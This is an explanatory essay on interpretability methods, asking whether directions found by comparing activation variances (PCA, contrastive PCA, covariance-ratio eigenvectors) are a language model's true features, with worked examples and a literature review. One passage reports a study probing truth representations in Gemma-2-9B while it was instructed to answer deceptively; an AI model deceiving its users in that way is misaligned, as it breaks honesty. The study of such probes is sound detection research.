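# Do directions found by comparing variances reveal a language model's features?

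## What would it mean for a model to have a true set of features?

For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of a language model computes a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's activation at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries and the network has 32 layers. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside such networks, has relied heavily on the idea that a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a cat, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The property is called a feature, and the vector along which the model represents it is its feature direction.

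Several methods look for feature directions by comparing how activations vary under two conditions and keeping the directions where the variation differs most. Such a comparison always returns some direction, which may be a feature direction or a mixture (a weighted sum of the directions of several features that vary together). Telling the two apart requires an account of what the real features are, and researchers do not agree on one.

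### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran Meta's LLaMA-2 models on short statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and recorded the activation at the final full stop. They then subtracted the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The result, called the difference of means, is a vector pointing from "false" to "true". They also shifted the activations along directions of this kind while the model was running, which made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations to change its output is called steering.

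The vector could be the model's truth feature, but it could also represent another property that the true statements share. The wording of the sentences doesn't obviously reveal which are true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tried to predict the labels from short runs of words alone and scored close to chance on most of the datasets. Marks and Tegmark suggested another candidate, "close association". Beijing and China go together in text whether or not anyone asserts anything about them, and in a dataset of plain statements about cities, the associated pairs are exactly the true ones. Inserting "not" separates the two properties, because "Beijing is not in China" is false even though the pair is still associated. At layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis separating true from false plain statements was roughly at right angles to the axis for their negations.

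Later work on a newer model strengthened this worry. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from activations, at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probe ranked false negated statements above true ones almost without exception. By the middle layers, it transferred well to negated statements. A researcher who tested only plain statements at layer 7 could therefore have mistaken a direction that mostly tracked something else for a truth feature.

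A direction can be written as a vector *w* of length one. The inner product *w*ᵀ*x* gives the position of activation *x* along *w*, and the variance of that number measures how widely the activations spread in that direction. This variance equals *w*ᵀΣ*w*, where Σ is the covariance matrix, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* records how much coordinates *i* and *j* vary together. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, so that Σ*w* = λ*w*, and λ is the variance along it. The eigenvector with the largest λ is the direction in which the activations spread most. Principal component analysis ranks the eigenvectors by λ. When Marks and Tegmark applied it to statements that differed in little except truth, the top two directions were enough to show the true and false statements separating.

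### The linear model and superposition

Most of the argument about features takes place inside one equation:

*x* = *As* + noise.

Each column of the matrix *A* is a feature direction, the list *s* gives the strength of each feature on the current input, and the noise is whatever the features don't account for. For a sentence about a happy cat, *s* has sizeable entries for "cat" and "happy" and zeros nearly everywhere else, so the activation is roughly the cat direction plus the happy direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave an influential statement of this picture, without the noise, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They stress that only the step from features to activations is linear, while working out from raw text whether it concerns a cat is a nonlinear computation.

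They also gave the standard example of a mixture, in which "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat+car" and "cat−car" seem to be mixtures of features. Comparing variances can easily produce the second pair. If two features vary independently, each with variance 1, along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the covariance matrix of the activations has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), with variances 1.6 and 0.4. These are the directions of the sum and difference of the two feature vectors. Either pair can describe every activation in the plane, so preferring "cat" and "car" requires some further argument.

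The problem is harder when a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, because the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five features through two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, since one active feature makes its neighbours look faintly active too, but sparse features are seldom active together, so there is little interference. High-dimensional spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension.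 Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

If superposition holds in language models, the feature directions form a dictionary rather than a basis. A basis of a *d*-dimensional space has exactly *d* vectors and gives every point one set of coordinates, while a dictionary can have far more than *d* entries, and then a point has many descriptions. In the pentagon, one feature at strength 1 produces the same activation as its two neighbours at about 1.62 each. The geometry alone doesn't determine which description is right. The usual criterion is sparsity, a preference for the description with fewer active features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on this principle: they are networks that rebuild each activation from a few entries of a learned dictionary.

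The number of features that fit into *d* dimensions depends on what "linear" means. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the claim that features add up linearly in the activation from the claim that a fixed direction can read each one back out. Suppose at most *k* of *m* features are active at once. If the features can be read out nonlinearly, on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions suffice. Requiring linear readout raises this to nearly *k*² log *m*. In both cases, the number of features can be exponential in *d*.

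Their analysis also shows why a feature's filter, the direction that reads it out, can differ from its pattern, the direction along which the model writes it. In the two-feature example above, the first feature's pattern is (1, 0), but a filter pointing the same way would also pick up the second feature. The filter (1, −0.75) reads the first feature at full strength and does not respond to the second. Here, "the feature direction" means the pattern. That choice is partly a matter of convention, but confusing the pattern with the filter leads to a wrong description of the model.

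### Three things "true feature" can mean

We still need to define what makes a column of *A* the right one. One definition is that it matches one of the causes that generated the data. For example, a writer chose whether a sentence would be true or false, and whether it would be in French or English, before any model processed it. Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, starts from this idea. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, researchers in this field assume that underlying variables produced the observations through an unknown process. They ask which assumptions would make those variables identifiable, meaning recoverable from the data up to trivial changes such as order and scale. Under this definition, a feature exists whether or not any model represents it, but recovering it depends on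 the causes varying separately. Joshi and colleagues note that if every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, even a method with theoretical guarantees will not separate the two.

A second answer is that a true feature is a variable the model uses to produce its output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, makes this precise by specifying a causal model of a task, with variables for the task's concepts, and identifying which part of the network's activation plays the same role as each variable. Intervening on that part should change the output as the causal model predicts. A variable can be a true feature even if a person would not use it for the same task.

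Features could also be defined as directions that people can interpret, where the texts that score highest share an obvious theme that someone can name. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to define features this way, because a network might rely on some chemical structure that nobody yet understands. The converse problem, where something looks interpretable but isn't a real feature, is perhaps more troubling in practice. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automated scores for how well a description fits a feature can be high even on random structure.

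The features a network represents linearly can differ from the labels people find natural, as an experiment with the board game Othello shows. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts the experiment, in which Nanda and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to examine a small network that had learned from records of Othello games. The natural label for a piece, and the one in the rulebook, is its colour. Probes for black against white reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours", from the standpoint of the player about to move, reached 99%. The two labellings carry the same information to anyone who knows whose turn it is, but black is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and no fixed direction can make that switch. A researcher who tested only for colour could easily have concluded that the network does not represent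 the board linearly at all.

Even a probe with 99% accuracy shows only that the information is present. Lee and colleagues stress the difference between forming a representation and using it. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read and what affected the answer. A probe read the count accurately from some late activations, although swapping them no longer affected the answer. Swapping some earlier activations did change the answer, although probes recovered little from them.

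In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model instructed to answer deceptively. Of the 100 SAE dictionary entries best aligned with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing entries that were on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing entries that were only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random entries flipped 1%. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because this is a small study of one probe at one layer and its units come from an SAE. But the ordering was the same across five reruns and on held-out data.

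We can expect the meanings to pick out the same features sometimes, because a model trained to predict text benefits from tracking whatever shaped the text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The network first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false linearly. This separation improved its predictions, so truth was both a property of the data and useful to the network.

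Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a single correct set exists. They assume that activations follow the linear model without noise, that feature strengths are sparse and directions well spread, and that the inputs cover enough combinations of features. They prove that, under these conditions, no other dictionary is as economical. Any smaller one that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until a tree appears alone, when the person needs a second word to cancel the sidewalk. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together, we could not tell them apart from the data.

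Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem holds only under certain conditions. As evidence that real models come close to meeting them, they report that about 70% of the features recovered by SAEs with some 4,000 entries reappeared in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 entries. A fixed underlying set of features would produce this result. However, they tested two embedding models, which turn text into vectors and do not generate it, and a dictionary entry can be stable across SAEs without the model computing anything with it.

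### Rivals to the linear model

Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis is true. The strong form, that every feature is a direction, already has counterexamples. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a researcher can blame any failure on having picked the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time, which seems right given how the truth probe behaved across layers.

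Days of the week are the best-known counterexample to the idea that every feature is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found them arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also showed by intervention that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Seven equally frequent points spaced evenly around a circle have the same variance along every direction in their plane, so although the plane is meaningful, the eigenvectors a variance-based method finds within it are arbitrary.

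Truth may need more than one dimension. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that it occupies a plane, with a second axis tied to whether the statement contains a negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) builds on this finding and reports that a single axis falls further behind a full probe the more facts the model lacks. Poulis and colleagues think the plane is only a temporary stage in the model's processing. At layer 7, the general truth direction accounted for about 0.1 of the truth-related variance and the negation-dependent direction for about 0.38. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33. By the middle layers, the general direction was dominant.

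Another objection is that a plain sum of concepts loses their structure, so the sequence 2, 1, 7 would get the same vector as 2, 7, 1. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes that networks bind each item to a role, such as "first position" or "subject", by multiplying the two vectors, and then add up the bound pairs. On simple subject-verb-object sentences, this scheme captured over 90% of the variance in embedding models and over 60% in language models. The scheme can still be written as *x* = *As* if every pair gets its own column of *A*. But those columns would be systematically related, and treating "chef as subject" and "chef as object" as unrelated features would miss what they share.

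Other accounts do not rely on global directions. Lee and colleagues list cases where representations of numbers lie along spirals in several language models, and where those of token positions lie on concentric shells in an older type of network. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides the activation space of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and ten directions of local variation. Some regions cover a single word in different contexts, while others cover a broad theme such as films or emotions. Rotating the ten directions among themselves leaves a region's modelled covariance unchanged, so Shafran and colleagues treat the local subspace as meaningful rather than any single axis. Moving activations towards a region's centre steered the models better than SAE features did in most of their comparisons. This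 does not refute global directions. But if the regional picture is right, a covariance computed over a large and varied body of text combines the variation between regions with the variation within them, and its eigenvectors may not match either kind of variation.

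## How are directions computed from two covariances, and why not use plain variance?

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs only one set of activations. It ranks the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, called principal components, by variance alone. A feature therefore ranks near the top only if it makes the activations vary a lot, regardless of what it means.

### Why variance is a poor guide to meaning

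Suppose a feature is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, always at strength *c*. It then adds a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*c*² along its direction. A feature active on half of all tokens at strength 1 adds 0.25, while one active on one token in a thousand adds about 0.025, even at strength 5. Ranking directions by plain variance therefore tends to favor common surface properties, such as whether a token is a noun, over rarer ones that a researcher may care about more. Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by choosing statements that differed in little except truth.

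Variance also depends on the scale of each coordinate. A few coordinates of a language model's activations tend to vary far more than the rest and dominate the total variance. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) cites a series of earlier studies for this pattern. If one coordinate out of 4,096 had a standard deviation of 50 and the others 0.5, that coordinate alone would hold about 71% of the variance, and the first principal component would point almost exactly along it. Deleting such coordinates isn't safe, because some carry structured information.

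Acharya and colleagues measured where concepts lie relative to high-variance directions, but they used the variance of the vocabulary rather than of the activations. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, with one row per token. The inner product of a row with the final activation gives that token's score as the next token. Acharya and colleagues took the outer product of each row with itself, averaged the resulting matrices, and computed the eigenvectors of the average. They call this average a covariance, although they did not subtract the mean row first (doing so barely changed the results). In their work, a high-variance direction is one along which the rows are large and spread out.

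The study covered 17 open models and 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as verb form, meaning or language. A concept's direction was the average difference between the final-layer activations for the two words of each pair. Going through the eigenvectors from highest variance to lowest, the researchers plotted the cumulative share of the concept vector's squared length against the cumulative share of the total variance. A concept spread in proportion to the variance would follow the diagonal. The signed area between the curve and the diagonal, which they call the Gini deviation, is negative when the concept lies mostly in low-variance directions. It was negative in all 17 models and averaged −0.282.

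Most of that figure has little to do with concepts, since random directions also scored between −0.16 and −0.28. A random vector has, on average, an equal share of its length along every eigenvector, but the variance is concentrated in the first few, so the random vector's curve also falls below the diagonal. Compared with random directions in the same model, the concept directions leaned further towards low variance in 13 of the 17 models, by 0.082 on average. The exceptions were the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

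Acharya and colleagues also obtained negative values from SAE features and probes, which addresses the concern that the negative values arose because subtracting paired activations had cancelled the high-variance part. But the probe results are weak evidence, because in Qwen2.5-3B the probe directions scored −0.185, close to the −0.175 for random directions.

The result was different when Acharya and colleagues computed directions from the vocabulary, by subtracting the unembedding rows of the paired words without running the model on any text. These directions leaned towards high variance, by 0.09 on average in the 11 models that allowed the test, while differences between random pairs of tokens leaned slightly towards low variance. So the same concept can have high variance in the vocabulary and low variance in the activations.

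The high-variance eigenvectors seem to carry somewhat more grammatical information. In six of eight models, a classifier predicted a word's part of speech better from the top tenth of the eigenvectors than from the bottom tenth. The largest gap was 5.2 percentage points. Both Qwen 2.5 models showed the reverse, as did both models tested on Chinese. These results don't directly test PCA on activations, whose high-variance directions may differ from those of the unembedding matrix, but they give a reason to doubt that a word-level concept will appear among the first few principal components.

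### Subtracting the background

A second set of activations can help if it contains the unwanted variation but not the variation of interest. The set under study is called the foreground, with covariance Σ_F, and the second set is called the background, with covariance Σ_B.

Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, illustrated the idea with 5,000 images of a handwritten 0 or 1 laid over photographs of grass. The grass varies more than the digits, so the first two principal components mixed the 0s and 1s together. Abid and colleagues then took other photographs of grass as the background and computed the eigenvectors of

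Σ_F − αΣ_B,

where α is a positive number that the researcher chooses. With α = 2, the images separated into two clusters, one for each digit. This is contrastive PCA. At α = 0 it is ordinary PCA on the foreground. As Hawke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, point out, it approaches the direction of least background variance as α grows, whatever the foreground looks like.

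Contrastive PCA picks the direction with the highest score, and a made-up case with three perpendicular directions shows how much that choice depends on α. The first direction varies a great deal in both sets, and its two variance estimates differ only by sampling error. The second direction's true variance doubles from one set to the other. The third direction hardly varies in either set.

| Direction | Foreground variance | Background variance | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 1.5 | Score at α = 3 | Ratio |
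|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, unchanged | 100 | 98 | 2 | −47 | −194 | 1.02 |
| Doubled | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Quiet, unchanged | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.005 | −0.02 | 1 |

At α = 1, the direction with the largest variance scores highest because a 2% error in its variance exceeds the real change in a direction with a smaller variance. At α = 3, the direction with the smallest variance scores highest because its penalty is the smallest. Only values of α between about 1.01 and 2.01 give the highest score to the direction whose variance really changed.

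The error in the high-variance direction is realistic in size. For normally distributed data, the typical error in an estimated variance is √(2/*n*) times the variance, or about 4.5% for *n* = 1,000 independent samples. In *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated data with 100 dimensions and doubled one condition's variance in the dimensions that ranked 71st and 72nd by variance. With 100,000 samples, subtracting the covariances at α = 1 revealed the change. With 1,000, sampling error in the high-variance dimensions hid it. Setting α = 2 recovered the right dimensions, but in another simulated dataset 2.6 worked while 2.2 and 3.0 did not.

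Abid and colleagues' software tries many values of α and returns a few that give distinct results. The researcher still has to choose among them, and the value that gives the clearest clusters may be the wrong one. When de Oliveira and colleagues compared happy and angry faces with neutral faces of the same people, the software returned α = 0.2 and α = 1.7. The smaller value gave cleaner clusters, but they reflected skin colour, which varied equally in both sets. The larger value separated the expressions. Without labels, nobody could have known which value to use. Abid and colleagues warn that the method includes no test of statistical significance and that the patterns it finds need separate validation.

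The standard software poses another problem for language models. *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis I* (Carilli, Jackson and Pachter, 2025) reports that the software first uses ordinary PCA to reduce any dataset with more than 1,000 dimensions to 1,000. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, this would discard the three quarters of dimensions with the lowest variance before the comparison began.

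### Dividing by the background

The last column of the table points to an alternative. Dividing the foreground variance by the background variance puts the doubled direction first, with nothing to tune. The aim is to find the *w* that maximises

*w*ᵀΣ_F*w* / *w*ᵀΣ_B*w*.

Carilli and colleagues derive the solution. Multiplying *w* by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so we can fix *w*ᵀΣ_B*w* at 1 and maximise the numerator. Setting the derivative of *w*ᵀΣ_F*w* − λ(*w*ᵀΣ_B*w* − 1) to zero gives

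Σ_F*w* = λΣ_B*w*.

Multiplying both sides by *w*ᵀ shows that λ is the ratio of the two variances. The solutions are covariance-ratio eigenvectors. If Σ_B is replaced with the identity matrix, they become ordinary principal components.

The ratio handles outlier coordinates better than PCA does. If a coordinate is a hundred times larger than its neighbours in both sets, the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. Any two eigenvectors satisfy *w*ᵢᵀΣ_B*w*ⱼ = 0, which means that the readings along them are uncorrelated in the background. The eigenvectors need not be orthogonal, which is an advantage when the features themselves are not orthogonal, as superposition implies.

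Researchers have arrived at this equation repeatedly. Carilli and colleagues trace it to Fisher's linear discriminant analysis of 1936 and to a 1990 method for separating two conditions in recordings of brain activity. *Efficient Image Splicing Localization via Contrastive Feature Extraction* (2019) called it cPCA++ and presented it as a faster replacement for contrastive PCA, since it needs no search over α.

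Generalized contrastive PCA, the method of de Oliveira and colleagues, has versions that maximise the ratio Σ_F/Σ_B, the relative change (Σ_F − Σ_B)/Σ_B, or the symmetric index (Σ_F − Σ_B)/(Σ_F + Σ_B), where each Σ in these fractions stands for the variance along *w*. A direction with ratio λ scores λ − 1 on the relative change and (λ − 1)/(λ + 1) on the index. Both scores rise with λ, so the three versions return the same directions in the same order when Σ_B is invertible. *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition* (Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi, 2025) showed that each version is a problem of the form *Ax* = λ*Bx*. De Oliveira and Sjulson (2025) accepted the point in *Response to comment on "Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets"*.

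They still disagreed about whether the method is supervised. Woller and colleagues argued that dividing the data into two sets amounts to labelling it. De Oliveira and Sjulson replied that the method, unlike linear discriminant analysis, doesn't try to predict those labels. The preprint by de Oliveira and colleagues includes an invented example that compares a university rugby team with the general population. Discriminant analysis would find height and weight, because the players are bigger on average. A comparison of variances would more likely find age and education, which vary much more in the general population. Similarly, a feature in a language model could be equally strong on average in two sets of text but vary more in one.

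Carilli and colleagues show that contrastive PCA approximates the ratio method when the foreground variance changes slowly near the best direction. The two methods return the same first direction when α equals λ₁, the largest ratio, because the top ratio eigenvector then scores exactly zero and no direction scores higher. This fits the simulation by de Oliveira and colleagues, where the variance had doubled and α = 2 worked. Setting α = λ₁ would also have given the right first direction in a case simulated by Carilli and colleagues, where they say contrastive PCA fails for every α. The software had tried only 0, 0.28, 5.99 and 129.15. However, finding λ₁ requires solving the ratio problem first.

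In practice, the calculation has five steps:

1. Record activations at one layer for both sets of text, subtract each set's own mean, and compute Σ_F and Σ_B. Any rescaling of coordinates should use the same factors for both sets. Scaling each set separately to variance 1, as Carilli and colleagues did with their gene data, removes changes in the variance of single coordinates and leaves only changes in how they vary together.
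2. Regularise the background by replacing Σ_B with Σ_B + εI, where ε is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. This adds ε to the background variance in every direction.
3. Whiten the activations by multiplying them by Σ_B^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the regularised matrix. This rescales the space so that the background has variance 1 in every direction, apart from the small effect of ε. In the example above, it divides the loud coordinate by 9.9 and the quiet one by 0.1.
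4. Run ordinary PCA on the whitened foreground, by taking the eigenvectors *u* of Σ_B^(−1/2)Σ_FΣ_B^(−1/2). The eigenvalues are the ratios λ.
5. Map each eigenvector back to the original space with *w* = Σ_B^(−1/2)*u*.

The result, *w*, is a filter. Its inner product with an original activation equals the inner product of *u* with the whitened activation. The filter may not read out a single feature, because that depends on conditions the calculation doesn't check.

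### Large ratios from small samples

The second step is necessary because dividing by a variance close to zero is risky. After subtracting the mean, *n* samples span at most *n* − 1 dimensions. *Contrastive PCA*, the guide to the statistics package multivarious, gives an example with 20 background samples in 100 dimensions, so at least 81 dimensions have no measured background variance. Σ_B is then singular (it has no inverse), and any foreground variation in those dimensions produces an infinite ratio. For activations with 4,096 entries, this happens whenever the background contains 4,096 tokens or fewer.

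Collecting somewhat more samples than dimensions makes Σ_B invertible, but the estimated ratios are still unreliable. Suppose both sets come from the same normal distribution, so every true ratio is 1. If each set has twice as many samples as dimensions, the largest estimated ratio is near 14 when the number of dimensions is large, by a standard result in random matrix theory. With ten times as many samples, it is still about 2.5. The method searches thousands of dimensions for the most extreme ratio, so it will find a direction where the background estimate is too low and the foreground estimate too high. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, ten times as many samples means 40,960 independent activations per set. Tokens from the same passage aren't independent, so real text would need more.

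The three directions from before can show the effect of εI. Suppose the background sample is now small, and the quiet direction's variance in it happens to be 0.0005 instead of 0.01.

| Direction | Foreground variance | Background variance | Ratio | Ratio with ε = 0.1 | Ratio with ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, unchanged | 100 | 98 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Doubled | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.18 |
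| Quiet, unchanged | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

Without regularisation, the quiet direction ranks first, with a ratio of 20 that comes entirely from sampling error. Adding 0.1 to every background variance removes this artefact and barely changes the other directions' ratios. Adding 10 is too much, because the background variance is then nearly the same in all directions and the loud direction ranks first, as it would in ordinary PCA.

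The ratio method therefore still has a free parameter when samples are scarce, but the choice of value matters less. Any ε between about 0.005 and 0.98 works here, a roughly two-hundredfold range, while the workable values of α in the first table spanned only a factor of two. *An Online Algorithm for Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a variant that it describes as less sensitive to its parameter than contrastive PCA. The variant replaces Σ_B with (1 − β)I + βΣ_B, where β lies between 0 and 1. Dividing this by β gives Σ_B + εI with ε = (1 − β)/β, so the eigenvectors are the same for matching settings. Carilli and colleagues object that the variant changes the overall scale of the variances, but this doesn't affect the eigenvectors.

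De Oliveira and colleagues instead first drop directions whose variance in the denominator is zero. This prevents division by zero, but directions with a small, badly estimated variance can remain. The symmetric index caps the score at 1, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because a direction with no measured background variance scores exactly 1 and still ranks first.

A feature that is active in the foreground and absent from the background should also produce a huge ratio, so discarding every huge ratio would be a mistake. A simple check is to measure the variances along *w* again in fresh activations from both sets. The ratio for the quiet direction would fall to about 1, while a real difference should persist.

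A high ratio doesn't imply high variance. In the simulation by de Oliveira and colleagues, generalized contrastive PCA correctly ranked the changed dimensions first, although they had less variance than most of the others. In the second table, the quiet direction was wrongly ranked first, with one ten-thousandth of the loud direction's variance.

Mixtures can have low variance too. Suppose "cat" and "car" lie along perpendicular directions and have variance 1 in both sets, with a correlation of 0.99 in the background and 0.9 in the foreground. The variance along "cat−car" is then 0.01 in the background and 0.1 in the foreground, so the ratio of foreground to background variance is 10, although neither feature varies more in the foreground. The mixture's foreground variance is a nineteenth of the variance along "cat+car". More data would not remove this error, because the change in correlation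 is real.

Ordinary PCA often returns a "high-variance mixture", a blend of whichever features dominate the activations, and so does contrastive PCA when α is too small. Some of the ratio method's misleading eigenvectors are also such mixtures, but others arise because dividing by the background variance favours directions along which the background barely varies.

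## When are the eigenvectors the features, and when are they mixtures?

The ratio method can recover feature directions exactly, but only under much stricter conditions than those needed to run the calculation. These conditions come from blind source separation, a branch of signal processing that recovers individual signals from recordings in which they overlap. In its standard problem, several people talk at once in a room with several microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. The recordings follow the same equation as activations in the linear model, *x* = *As*, and the researcher has to work out both the weights *A* and the voices *s* from the recordings *x*.

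### The favourable case

A single covariance matrix isn't enough to separate the voices, even if they are uncorrelated. Whitening the recordings turns the voices' directions into perpendicular axes with variance 1 along each, but any rotation of those axes fits the whitened data equally well. *Blind source separation of non-stationary sources using second-order statistics* shows that this ambiguity disappears if the voices' power changes over time. *Blind Source Separation via Generalized Eigenvalue Decomposition* (Parra and Sajda, 2003) points out that the voices can then be separated by solving the equation behind the ratio method, Σ_F*w* = λΣ_B*w*. For a language model, Σ_F and Σ_B come from two sets of text instead of two stretches of a recording.

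The proof is short. Suppose that *A* is square and invertible, which means that there are exactly as many features as dimensions and that no feature direction is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose also that *A* is the same in both conditions, that the features are uncorrelated with one another within each condition, and that there is no noise. Write *a*ᵢ for the direction of feature *i*, *b*ᵢ for its variance in the background and *f*ᵢ for its variance in the foreground. Then

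Σ_B = *b*₁*a*₁*a*₁ᵀ + … + *b*_d*a*_d*a*_dᵀ,

and Σ_F is the same sum with each *b* replaced by the matching *f*. Now take the vector *w*ᵢ whose inner product is 1 with *a*ᵢ and 0 with every other feature direction. Exactly one such vector exists, and it is column *i* of *A*^(−T), the transpose of the inverse of *A*. Multiplying it by either covariance matrix removes every term of the sum except one:

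Σ_B*w*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ*a*ᵢ and Σ_F*w*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ*a*ᵢ.

Therefore Σ_F*w*ᵢ = (*f*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ)Σ_B*w*ᵢ. This means *w*ᵢ is a covariance-ratio eigenvector with λ = *f*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ, the ratio of feature *i*'s two variances. If no two features have the same ratio, these are the only eigenvectors, apart from rescaled copies.

The eigenvectors are therefore the columns of *A*^(−T), while the feature directions are the columns of *A*. Even when every assumption holds, the method returns filters, and getting the features takes a further step.

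### From filters to patterns

Suppose a model has two dimensions and two features, "French" at 0° and "formal" at 60°. In the background both have variance 1. In the foreground, the variance of "French" rises to 4 and that of "formal" stays at 1. The covariance matrices are

Σ_B, with rows (1.25, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.75), and

Σ_F, with rows (4.25, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.75).

The top eigenvector lies at −30°, perpendicular to "formal", and its ratio of 4 is correct. Projecting onto this vector reads "French" perfectly, but the vector is 30° away from the direction along which the model writes "French". Plain PCA on the foreground would come closer, about 7° away, but its reading would also pick up some of "formal".

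Multiplying the eigenvectors by the background covariance Σ_B fixes this. The eigenvector at −30° turns to exactly 0°. The other eigenvector, which lies at 90° and has a ratio of 1, turns to 60°. Multiplying by Σ_F gives the same two directions, because Σ_F*w* is a multiple of Σ_B*w* for each eigenvector *w*.

This correction is a special case of a result by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They worried that researchers were reading a classifier's weights as a map of where in the brain a process occurs, which could mislead a surgeon deciding where to cut. In one of their examples, two classes differ in their average on one measurement channel but not on another, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the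 informative one, because it uses the uninformative channel to cancel noise. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone and 0.04 for the other.

Haufe and colleagues proved that a set of filters *W* has exactly one matching set of patterns, Σ_x*W*Σ_ŝ^(−1), if the part of the data that the patterns don't explain is uncorrelated with the filters' readings. Here Σ_x is the covariance of the data and Σ_ŝ is the covariance of the readings. For a single filter, or several with uncorrelated readings, the pattern for each filter *w* is Σ_x*w* up to scale, which is the covariance of each data coordinate with that filter's reading. In the classifier example, this formula correctly gives the uninformative channel zero weight in the pattern.

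A filter and its pattern point the same way only if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others. Otherwise, the angle between them can be large. If "formal" were at 10° instead of 60°, the filter for "French" would lie at −80°, and its cosine with the "French" direction would be 0.17. In high dimensions, the angle is large even when every pair of features is nearly perpendicular, because a filter must be perpendicular to all the other features at once. Suppose 4,096 features point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Two of them typically have a cosine of about 0.016, yet the median cosine between a feature and its own filter is about 0.01. A researcher who compared the raw eigenvector with a known feature direction would wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

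Steering with the filter also changes other features, for the same reason. In the example with "French" at 0° and "formal" at 60°, adding the filter (the unit vector at −30°) to an activation raises "French" by 1.15 but lowers "formal" by 0.58, whereas adding the pattern changes only "French".

However, Haufe and colleagues stress that the patterns this correction gives are only as correct as the decomposition that produced the filters. If *w* responds to a blend of features, Σ_B*w* will be a blend too, and the calculation won't show this.

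### Ties, correlations and moving directions

Now suppose the variance of "formal" also rises to 4. Then Σ_F = 4Σ_B, so every direction in the plane has a ratio of 4 and the eigenvectors are arbitrary. More generally, when features share a ratio, the method finds the space that their filters span but cannot identify which directions within it are the filters.

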